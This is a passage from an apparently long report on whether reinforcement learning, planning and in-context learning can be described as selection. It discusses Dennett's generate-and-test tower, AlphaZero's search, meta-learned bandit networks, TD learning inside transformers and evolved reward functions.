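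The selection analogy fails for particular behaviours. One is a rat's first direct route home from a new starting point. Another is the drop in lever pressing after the food has lost its value away from the lever, even though the rat had pressed many times and never with a bad result. The analogy still fits the overtrained rat that keeps pressing, and the part of people's choices in the two-step task that followed the last reward regardless of the transition. In familiar conditions, an observer can't tell a planner from a Q-learner, because both go Left on their hundredth trip through an unchanged maze.

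## Whether planning is selection inside the head

A planner that goes Left on its first visit to the maze has never gone Left there before, but it has compared Left with Right and rejected Right. The main reply to the case from planning is that, in making this comparison, the agent does try its options, but it tries them in its model and drops the bad ones before they can do any harm.

### The inner environment

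The best-known version of the reply is in the philosopher Dennett's 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", collected in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981). Dennett starts by arguing that economists can assume people know what they want and act sensibly to get it, but psychologists have to explain how there can be such creatures. Putting a clever controller in the brain doesn't help, because psychologists would then have to explain the controller. The explanation has to end in parts so simple that they need no intelligence.

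Natural selection meets this requirement for the design of bodies, and the law of effect meets it for some behaviour. Dennett thinks this is why behaviourists kept the law even when they had to invent rewards to defend it, such as the satisfaction of a "curiosity drive" in rats that learned a maze without food.

He accepts that the law can strengthen only behaviour that has already occurred, whereas people, and even monkeys, often think out a course of action first. He therefore proposes that the animal has a second environment, inside its brain. This inner environment is any region that potential actions (strictly, the brain wiring that would produce them) can affect, and that in turn makes some of those actions more likely. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. Mutants spread if their inner environments favour useful actions and die out if they favour harmful ones.

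How much such a filter helps depends on how much information about the world it contains. Suppose one in ten of an animal's possible actions is good for it, and the filter passes 80% of the good actions and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 actions it passes 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 31% of the actions the animal takes are good, instead of 10%. Tossing a coin for each action would leave the figure at 10%. A filter that passed 20% of the good actions and 80% of the bad ones would reduce it to less than 3%.

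Dennett describes this as the environment delegating its selective function to something in the organism, much as pain had earlier taken over that function from death. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who defended a similar view at about the same time, called such substitutes vicarious selectors. Sweetness, for example, stands in for nourishment. An animal that likes sweet food can find a good diet without first starving on bad ones, but it will also eat saccharin, which is sweet but not nourishing.

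### Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), arranges these ideas in a series that he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test:

| Creature | What varies | What does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | whole organisms, with their behaviour fixed at birth | survival and reproduction |
| Skinnerian | actions that the animal performs | reward and punishment |
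| Popperian | actions that the animal only considers | an inner environment |

The term "Popperian creature" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Such a creature's first attempt is already better than chance, while a Skinnerian creature can learn from its first attempt only if it survives.

The inner environment doesn't have to be a miniature copy of the world. Dennett counts a pilot who has only read a book about emergencies as just as Popperian as one who has trained in a flight simulator. He also counts bodily reactions, as when a rat avoids anything that smells like a new food that made it sick, or a crawling baby refuses to cross a sheet of glass over a drop though it has never fallen. By this standard, mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and many invertebrates are Popperian.

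Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this standard is too low. If any effect of experience on an animal's first action counts as a filter, then classical conditioning is enough, and Pavlov's dogs would count as Popperian. Planning is a kind of variation and selection only if something inside the animal assesses what an action would lead to, which the rat that avoids a smell need not do.

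He thinks people clearly meet the higher standard and that some other mammals and birds may. In one experiment he reviews, researchers gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box. Both saw enough of how it worked that anyone who understood the cause should have realized that a new action of their own would release the reward. The children worked this out, but the crows only repeated actions that had already earned them a reward.

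The devaluation experiments are better evidence for planning in rats, but they don't show whether a rat first tries out the lever press in its imagination or considers any alternative.

### Whether all learning needs generate-and-test

Dennett also makes the stronger claim that every process of genuine learning must contain generate-and-test somewhere. He treats learning as a system redesigning itself, and asks where the information in the new design comes from. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system hasn't redesigned itself. If the old design already settled the new one, the system has only followed a fixed programme, like a bird building its nest by instinct. Otherwise the old design leaves something open, and either chance or whatever input happens to arrive fills the gap. The new design will then tend to be better only if the old one can reject bad contributions, which makes the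 process selection.

The weak point of the selection analogy is its treatment of input. Observations are arbitrary in the sense that the learner's design doesn't determine them, but unlike mutations, they carry information about the thing to be learned. The Monte Carlo method, for example, moves an estimate toward an observed return rather than proposing several estimates and rejecting the worse ones.

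Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about animals. Between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures he places Humean ones, after David Hume, which learn that one event predicts another. A very simple circuit can do this. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, A responds to food and B to a bell, and at first only A can make C fire. If the bell and the food come together, B is active when C fires, and the connection from B to C strengthens until the bell alone can make C fire. An animal could learn this way even if it were insensitive to reward. Trial-and-error learning is more demanding, because the consequences of an action have to affect later behaviour.

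Humean learning also seems to be the older kind. A 2013 survey of invertebrates by Perry, Barron and Cheng reports it in most groups of animals with a left and a right side, including in a worm with 302 neurons, but reports trial-and-error learning in only some of those groups. Godfrey-Smith notes that some abilities may have gone unreported. But if the pattern is real, natural selection first produced a way of learning that was not itself selection, then built trial-and-error learning on top of it. After that, he thinks the tower becomes a network, in which abstraction, mapping, imitation and causal reasoning can evolve separately.

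Dennett can answer that natural selection presumably produced the rule that strengthens the connection. He argues similarly that the steps of a computer program with no generate-and-test are "given", like an instinct, and that an earlier design process explains them. This answer saves the claim by changing it to say that selection lies somewhere in the history of every intelligent system. Dennett says that his argument leaves open where selection happens and how often. He adds that no one can tell by inspection whether a stroke of genius is a new invention or the playing out of an old one. So the argument doesn't establish that a planner selects while it plans; whether it does depends on the algorithm.

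### What planning algorithms do

Tree search fits the reply best, since it follows many lines of play and gives more attention to those that do well. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes the resemblance exact. It shows that AlphaZero's simulations spread themselves over the available moves roughly in the proportions y(a) that maximize

Σ_a Q(a)y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

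Here Q(a) is the average value found after move a, P is the network's prior, and KL measures how far y has moved from P. The weight λ is c√N/(m + N), where N is the number of simulations, m the number of moves and c the constant in AlphaZero's search rule, so the prior matters less as the search goes on. The solution is

y(a) = λP(a)/(k − Q(a))

where k is the constant that makes the proportions sum to one. In the earlier example, move X had a prior of 0.8 and an average value of 0.1, and move Y had a prior of 0.2 and an average value of 0.5. With c = 1 and unchanged average values, the targets are:

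| Move | Prior | Target after 10 simulations | Target after 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

After ten simulations, Y had received only two, far below its target, and the next simulation went to Y. The paper proves that each new simulation always goes to a move whose share is no higher than its target (counting one extra visit for every move).

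The formula is close to one the report has already used. When λ is large, it becomes approximately

y(a) = P(a)[1 + (Q(a) − Q̄)/λ]

where Q̄ is the average of Q under the prior. This is one small step of the replicator equation, with estimated value as fitness. A defender of the analogy could hardly ask for a closer match.

However, the candidates don't need to compete for shares. The researchers also built a version of AlphaZero that computes the target directly from the Q-values instead of waiting for the counts to approach it. It did better than the original on Atari games and control tasks, especially with few simulations. This version still tries out candidates, because the Q-values come from simulated lines.

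AlphaZero also departs from pure selection because priors trained on earlier searches determine which moves the next search examines. Suppose the other moves score about 0.5, and the program gives an untried move a value of 0. With c = 1, the search tries a move with a prior of 0.2 after about 7 simulations, but it would need about 250,000 to try a move with a prior of 0.001, so in practice it never does.

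For positions the program has searched before, the priors seem to be simply retained results. But the network also supplies priors for positions the program has never met, where scores from other positions determine which untried moves come first. The score therefore guides new variation, which the fourth mark of pure selection rules out. Dennett's looser notion allows this. Following the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, he holds that generate-and-test is inefficient unless the generator favours plausible candidates.

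Backward induction fits the reply less well. In the maze it compares the two actions in each room and then the two doors, but it never compares the four complete courses. In a longer maze with ten choices in a row, where the rooms at each stage open onto the same two rooms at the next, there are 1,024 courses, but backward induction needs only 19 comparisons. Each comparison does reject an option, but if that makes it a small selection, then any program that picks the larger of two numbers is also selecting, and the claim that planning is selection means little more than that planners choose.

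A planner that follows a slope revises a single plan without comparing it to others. In the cart example from the section on critics, the best push according to the model is 3. An agent that plans a push before making it can start from 1 and, with a step size of 0.1, follow the slope to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984. The slope determines each revision, and the agent never generates a rival plan and rejects it. An agent that can do algebra can skip these revisions and solve for the best push directly.

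### Human invention and Darwinian brains

Some human thinking does look like generate-and-test. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, describes the psychologist Dean Simonton's study of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. The sketches didn't improve steadily toward the final figures. Picasso seems to have produced many variants and chosen among them later. Wasserman, a behaviourist, goes further than Dennett and suggests that selection by consequences may explain human invention without appealing to design or intention. He objects to Dennett's later description of people as "truly intelligent designers".

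The evidence is lopsided, though. Wasserman's examples, which also include the violin and the Post-it note, are long projects whose makers left a record of earlier versions. A plan worked out in the head leaves no such record. And Picasso's sketches were real objects that he could look at, so his case is weak evidence about what happens when all the options are imaginary.

Other researchers propose that a more literal form of evolution occurs in brains. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) reviews these theories. An early one came from Gerald Edelman, who had helped establish that the immune system works by selection. The body makes many different antibodies, partly at random, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply. Edelman proposed that groups of neurons compete in a similar way, a theory that became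 known as neural Darwinism.

*Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* recounts Francis Crick's objection that nothing in the theory corresponds to a replicator. The paper replies that an organism can choose from a repertoire without a replicator, but grants that a theory of this kind is not evolutionary. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* reports that experiments now support selection among neurons and their connections during development. But it counts this as a single round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeats the process, starting each round from the offspring of the last.

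Newer models, known as Darwinian neurodynamics, add the missing copying. In these models, patterns of activity can multiply, and a brain could in principle copy such patterns much faster than it could grow neurons. In a 2021 model that Hamidi and Deacon describe, many small networks each produce a sequence of activity that represents one solution to a problem, and the sequences for better solutions spread to neighbouring networks. They cite Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), among others, for the claim that known rules of synaptic change could support this kind of selection.

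The models show that such a process is possible, but not that it happens. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which supports the idea, concedes that no experiment has demonstrated neuronal copying, and Hamidi and Deacon still call the mechanisms "admittedly hypothetical". They also mention that people working on a problem often make no progress for a long time and then advance suddenly, as some lineages do in evolution. This is weak evidence, because a tree search can also run for a long time before finding a good line.

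Even these supporters don't classify looking ahead as evolution. Hamidi and Deacon treat tree search as a separate method that could work alongside evolution in the brain. They expect tree search to do well when the agent has an accurate model and can check solutions easily.

### Two claims about planners

The reply from inner selection conflates the claim that planning contains selection, because the planner generates options and rejects some of them, with the claim that selection on real outcomes has shaped the planner. Either can be true without the other. A chess program with a hand-written scoring rule may reject thousands of lines before each move, even though no game it has played has changed it. If Gallistel is right that rats divide their time between two levers by an innate rule, then real outcomes shaped that rule over many generations, but a rat can follow it without comparing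 any options.

AlphaZero fits both claims, because it searches among candidate moves and the results of its games train the estimates that score them. But selection by search and selection by game results can still favour different moves. KataGo's search compared possible moves and chose the ones that built large rings of stones, which its attackers then captured to win the game.

People often say that training "selects for" behaviour that earned reward. This claim is about real outcomes, so the fact that a planner selects among imagined ones does not support it.

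## In-context learning with fixed weights

In the planners described so far, people wrote the search procedure and training supplied the estimates it used. Training can also produce a learning procedure. Some networks keep improving at a new task after their weights have stopped changing, which is called in-context learning. They can do this because their experience of the task stays in their memory or input and affects what they do next. The selection analogy fits this improvement poorly, because training selects among weights and these weights do not change.

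### Slot machines and a network with a memory

Two groups demonstrated this in 2016 with small networks and simple problems called bandits. A bandit is a row of slot-machine levers, or arms. In the basic version, each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, which the player doesn't know. The player has to use some pulls to find out which arm pays most often and the rest to collect from that arm.

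*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, whose memory is the internal activity it carries from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it outputs a probability for each possible action. The researchers kept the memory through all the pulls on one bandit problem, then wiped it and drew new reward rates for the next.

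A policy-gradient method trained the weights to raise the total reward over each whole problem. Because the pay rates are random, weights that always favour arm 3 earn no more than chance. Weights earn more only if they make the next pull depend on the rewards already received. A pull that pays nothing can still gain credit if it leads to better choices later, because its return includes later rewards. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this slow training of the weights the outer loop. The inner learner is the faster process that then runs in the network's activity.

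Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with standard algorithms on 1,000 problems for each setting. One was Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible pay rate for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Another was UCB1, which gives a bonus to arms it has rarely pulled. They also used an approximation of the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related problem.

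| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network performed about as well as human-designed algorithms, except with 50 arms and 500 pulls. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method on that problem, it matched that method. So this kind of network could implement a better learning procedure than the one it learned from reward.

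Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used an actor-critic method to train a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network new problems. It lost less reward through wrong choices than UCB and Thompson sampling did, but more than the Gittins method. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. The network did no better than chance when the reward was left out of its inputs.

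### Choosing an arm it has never tried

When the arms are independent, the inner learner's choices still look a lot like selection, because it tries arms and returns to those that gave rewards. Wang and colleagues also ran experiments in which the choices do not resemble selection.

In one of them, the two arms' pay rates always added up to 1. Suppose one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player, not knowing which is which, pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that arm 2 is the better one is now 75%. Its expected pay rises from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, although the player hasn't pulled it. On such problems, networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins method and better than networks trained on independent arms.

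Another experiment had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. Arm 11 gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so that 0.2 meant arm 2. Its average reward was 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. A learner that strengthened actions according to their immediate reward would learn to avoid arm 11. The trained network pulled arm 11 once and then used its other four pulls on the best arm. This gives an average total reward of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms in turn until the best one appears.

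Within a single problem, the network chose an arm it had not tried there because of the reward from a different arm. This choice lacks the first two marks of pure selection, as planning does. Across many problems, however, the outer loop had repeatedly tried the whole strategy and strengthened it because of the reward it produced.

In a third experiment, the reward rates changed during each problem, slowly in some and quickly in others, and the network had to infer which kind of problem it had. It gave more weight to recent rewards when the rates changed quickly, and lost less reward than a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed step size. This supports the earlier objection to Gallistel that past reinforcement could have taught his rats to shift abruptly between levers.

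The network also showed the planner's pattern in a version of the two-step task, switching its first choice after a reward that followed a rare transition. It had no built-in model, and its weights came from model-free learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other explanations, such as the learned habits Akam and colleagues described.

### Learning from records of learning

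The outer loop doesn't need to use reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns many tasks separately while the researchers record each run. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in these records from a history that covers many episodes. Because the recorded agent improves during each run, predicting its next action well means predicting a somewhat better policy than the one in the history.

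The transformer can then act on a new task with its own history as input. It improves without any change to its weights and needs less experience than the algorithm it learned from. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a transformer also improves on bandits whose best arms are the opposite of those in training, so it can't simply have memorised good actions. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that trains a transformer to predict both a policy and a value function from its context, which gives the inner learner something like a critic.

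In algorithm distillation, training favours weights that accurately predict the recorded actions, including clumsy early actions that earned no reward. Training therefore selects the in-context learner for its predictive accuracy, even though the learner is also useful for earning reward.

### TD learning without changing the weights

These experiments show that a network can learn in context, but not how it does so. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, worked out one way exactly. Their transformer receives a column of numbers for each step an agent has taken: the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. They proved that, with suitable weights, each layer performs the update

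w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)] φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, w·φ(s) is its estimated value, and the sum covers all n steps in the input. This is TD(0) applied to every step at once. The list w exists only implicitly, in the network's activity while it processes the input, and is not part of the network's weights.

Suppose the input contains the two maze episodes from which a TD learner learned earlier: Left and then a reward of 4, followed by Left and then no reward. With a separate feature for each state, no discounting and α/n = 0.25, the estimates change from layer to layer like this:

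| After layer | Value of the start | Value of room A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 |

With more layers, both values approach 2, the average reward in the input. Credit moves back from the room to the start between one layer and the next, without the extra trip through the maze that the earlier learner needed.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, using TD errors to improve its value estimates. Its weights ended up close to those in the proof, although other weights would have implemented the residual-gradient method instead. TD learning did not emerge when every task had the same transitions or the same features, presumably because a simpler method was then enough. The work covers estimating values but not choosing actions,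 and most of it uses a simplified kind of transformer.

A large language model trained only to predict text may do something similar. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a task with the same layout as the two-room maze. Over 30 episodes it often found the best course, and Q-learning described its choices better than a model that considered only immediate reward. The 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance.

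The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. When they set this feature to zero, the model earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation to zero did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

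Chance may have inflated the 0.58 correlation, since it was the highest among many features. The comparison feature is also a weak control, because the model might hardly use a feature that correlates with nothing. The effect of removing the TD-like feature is better evidence than the correlation. A TD-like signal also appeared without reward, as a dopamine signal did in some of the rat experiments, when the model was predicting the next name in a partly random walk around a hidden network. Removing a TD-like feature in this task lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

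### Plans inside a model-free agent

An inner process can plan as well as learn. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called DRC, which played Sokoban well after model-free training. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it can run several rounds of computation before each move. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

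Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's route. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans the probes decoded became more accurate.

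To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' patterns to the network's memory to cancel the short route and start the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route, across the network's three layers.

| Edited plan | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns of similar size |
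|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, each represent a direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from the square. Learned connections extend a path forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, the activity there turns negative. The negative activity spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

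Wiping the earlier contents of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of this gap comes from the difference in the number of channels, but wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend paths.

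The competition between paths fits the idea of selection inside the head, but a path can lose because it would run into a wall, before the agent makes any of its moves. Training by reward produced this planner without anyone designing it, although a memory shaped like the board probably made it much easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

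### Language models that see their own rewards

Song and colleagues tested whether language models can learn from reward in context. They showed the model all its earlier attempts at a task, each with a numerical reward, and asked for another attempt. One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when it made independent attempts and the researchers used the true answer to pick the best, and 47% when it revised its work using its own written criticism. GPT-4.1 also generated the rewards, by scoring each step for how likely it was to lead to 24.

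Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero or showed the model only its last three attempts. This suggests that the rewards mattered and that the model wasn't just trying many different answers. On AIME maths problems, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B scored lower with this method (80.0%) than with written self-criticism (83.3%). Song and colleagues also note that language models still do worse than standard algorithms on bandit problems.

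Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested a model with 9 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems and a text game about science experiments. The model improved when it could see its earlier attempts and their true rewards, but it improved about as much when the rewards were random or missing. Most of the improvement remained even when the researchers reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best.

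In a second test they showed six models the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. Seeing the attempts with their true rewards helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In only 14 of these did the true rewards beat both random and reversed ones. (Ties counted against the true rewards.)

The 9-billion-parameter model seemed mostly to copy earlier attempts. When it saw none, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten the researchers had collected. Showing it those ten without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. With true rewards attached the figure was 30.5%, and with every attempt labelled a failure it was still about 27%. True rewards made the model repeat its best attempt slightly more and its worst attempt slightly less. This behaviour is closer to the value-free repetition that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice than to the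 law of effect.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. The Game of 24 also gave a reward for each step, which might help a model find its mistake, whereas a program got one score for the whole attempt. Improvement across attempts is therefore not enough to show that a language model learns from reward, and the experimenter also has to change the rewards and check whether the behaviour changes with them.

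### What each description predicts

The bandit networks learned from reward because training favoured weights that made them do so, as those weights earned more reward. In that sense the outer loop was close to selection, though not purely selection, since Wang and colleagues trained their networks with a critic. This doesn't apply to every inner learner, because algorithm distillation and the training of Llama 3 to predict text both favoured accurate prediction, whether or not the predicted behaviour had earned any reward.

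Even where reward did shape the inner learner, "training selected this behaviour" could mean that training fixed particular actions or that it shaped a way of learning. The two readings predict different results when the task changes and the weights stay frozen:

| Change | If training fixed particular actions | If training shaped a learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pay rates of the same kind | chance | finds the better arm | close to the best algorithms |
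| Best arms opposite to those in training | keeps choosing the old arms | moves to the new ones | the distilled transformer improved |
| No reward among the inputs | no difference | chance | chance |
| Linked arms in training, independent arms at test | chance | relies on a link that no longer exists | worse than training on independent arms |

The last row shows where the history of selection still matters. Suppose a network trained only on arms whose pay rates add up to 1 is now given arms that pay 0.6 and 0.9. If it starts with the first arm and wins 60% of the time, the old rule implies that the other arm pays only 0.4, so the network may never try it. The inference is valid, but it rests on an assumption that is no longer true, and nothing corrects that assumption while the weights stay frozen. If training resumed, weights that made the network try the second arm would earn more, and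 the outer loop would begin to favour them.

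## How evolution shapes what a learner counts as good

In the bandit experiments, researchers supplied the reward that trained the networks. Animals also learn from reward, but their brains have to turn tastes, sights and pains into a signal that one outcome was better than another. The survey *Learning and evolution* points out that an animal's senses take in a huge amount of information, which shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. It suggests that evolution may be able to turn this information into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

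### An inherited evaluator in a simulated world

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to shelter in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and from the same input the evaluation network produced a single number for how good the situation was. Agents inherited the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, with some mutation. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and was used to train the action network.

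After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. If the number had gone up, the move became more likely in that situation, and if it had gone down, the move became less likely. The training signal was therefore

E(now) − E(a moment ago)

This is the TD error with no reward and no discounting. An ordinary TD learner learns its value estimates from reward, but these agents inherited theirs, and nothing they experienced could correct a mistake in them. An agent that rated being near carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably die before it left many offspring.

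Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, and that learning alone did better than evolution alone. However, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper gave few of its settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps.

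| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The first two groups rank in the same order as in the original, but evolution contributed little. Populations with both learning and evolution survived only 60 steps longer than those with learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Two thousand steps may be too few for evolution to do much, since Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million. The second row also counts against the idea that evolved evaluators explain the benefit of learning, because selection had not shaped the evaluations in that group. The design of the agents mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists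 of soft rules, populations with learning alone survived for 1,149 steps.

The very long runs of the original produced two further effects. First, agents initially learned to approach plants because their evaluation networks rated plants highly, but their descendants approached plants from birth. The second effect, shielding, occurs because selection keeps an inherited evaluator accurate only where the agent's behaviour still depends on it. If agents flee from carnivores from birth, it hardly matters how their evaluation networks rate carnivores, so mutations can spoil that rating with little harm to the agent.

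### How learning can guide evolution

The shift from learned to inborn behaviour is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The results of learning don't pass into the genes, though it sounds as if they do. Hinton and Nowlan showed how the effect works with a deliberately extreme model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

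Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. Each connection is controlled by one gene, which can make the connection present, make it absent, or leave it to be set by learning. The organism learns only by trying random settings until the network works.

Without learning, evolution has to find one combination among 2²⁰, or about a million, and a genome with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. An organism that had the right combination would probably not pass it on, because its offspring would inherit only some of the genes. In the simulation, evolution without learning never solved the problem.

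Now suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten switches. Each trial has one chance in 1,024 of finding the right settings, so an organism that makes 1,000 trials succeeds about 62% of the time. The ten correct genes are now worth having. As Houghton (2024) puts it in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection then favours organisms with fewer switches, because they succeed sooner. This pressure weakens when few switches remain, since an organism with two needs only four trials on average.

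Learning changes which organisms reproduce, but it doesn't direct genetic variation, so the process keeps the fourth mark of pure selection. It is uncertain how much this effect of learning matters in nature. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that it is of little interest if partial solutions are already useful without learning.

The model also assumes that an organism can recognise when its network works, because otherwise it wouldn't know when to stop changing the switches. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must come before the Baldwin effect. Even learning by random search needs an evaluator, and their model doesn't explain how the organism got one.

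### Evolving the starting point

Evolution can also give a learner a good starting point. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) bred networks for how well they performed after a short period of training. Each child inherited the weights its parent had before training, with a little random noise, so no network passed on what it had learned.

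In one supervised learning task, networks were given the right answers and learned which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. But with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, evolution itself used about 40 million passes, so it reduces the total number of passes only if a great many descendants benefit.

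The result for reinforcement learning was much weaker. Evolution alone and gradient training alone each produced networks that could balance a pole for the full 1,000 steps. Networks from the combined method managed about 5 steps, no better than the 7 of an untrained network. The combined method's networks still made choices that overlapped with those of the successful networks more than chance would explain, which Midler and Vazquez take as a sign of latent learning.

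The journal eLife published the preprint with reviews and assessed its evidence as incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that went through repeated training and noise without selection. The other pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited starting conditions rather than learned results, and considered the method a rediscovery of ES-MAML. The faster learning in the first task is still a clear example of evolution improving a network's ability to learn without teaching it the task.

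### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

If evolution builds a reward signal, the obvious design is to reward whatever increases fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether this is best. They define the optimal reward function for a learner as the one that maximizes

E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from that reward function in a randomly drawn environment, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories. The agent sees only the reward, not F. The reward function is good if agents that learn from it end up with high fitness.

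In their first experiment, a Q-learner lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it isn't hungry adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

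The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank often and ate too little.

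The agent could in principle have discovered the use of water from food rewards alone, since Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a world like this. A penalty for thirst probably helps because the agent then doesn't have to work out a long chain of consequences in a limited life. So the best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal, and an agent that learns faster or lives longer might need less help.

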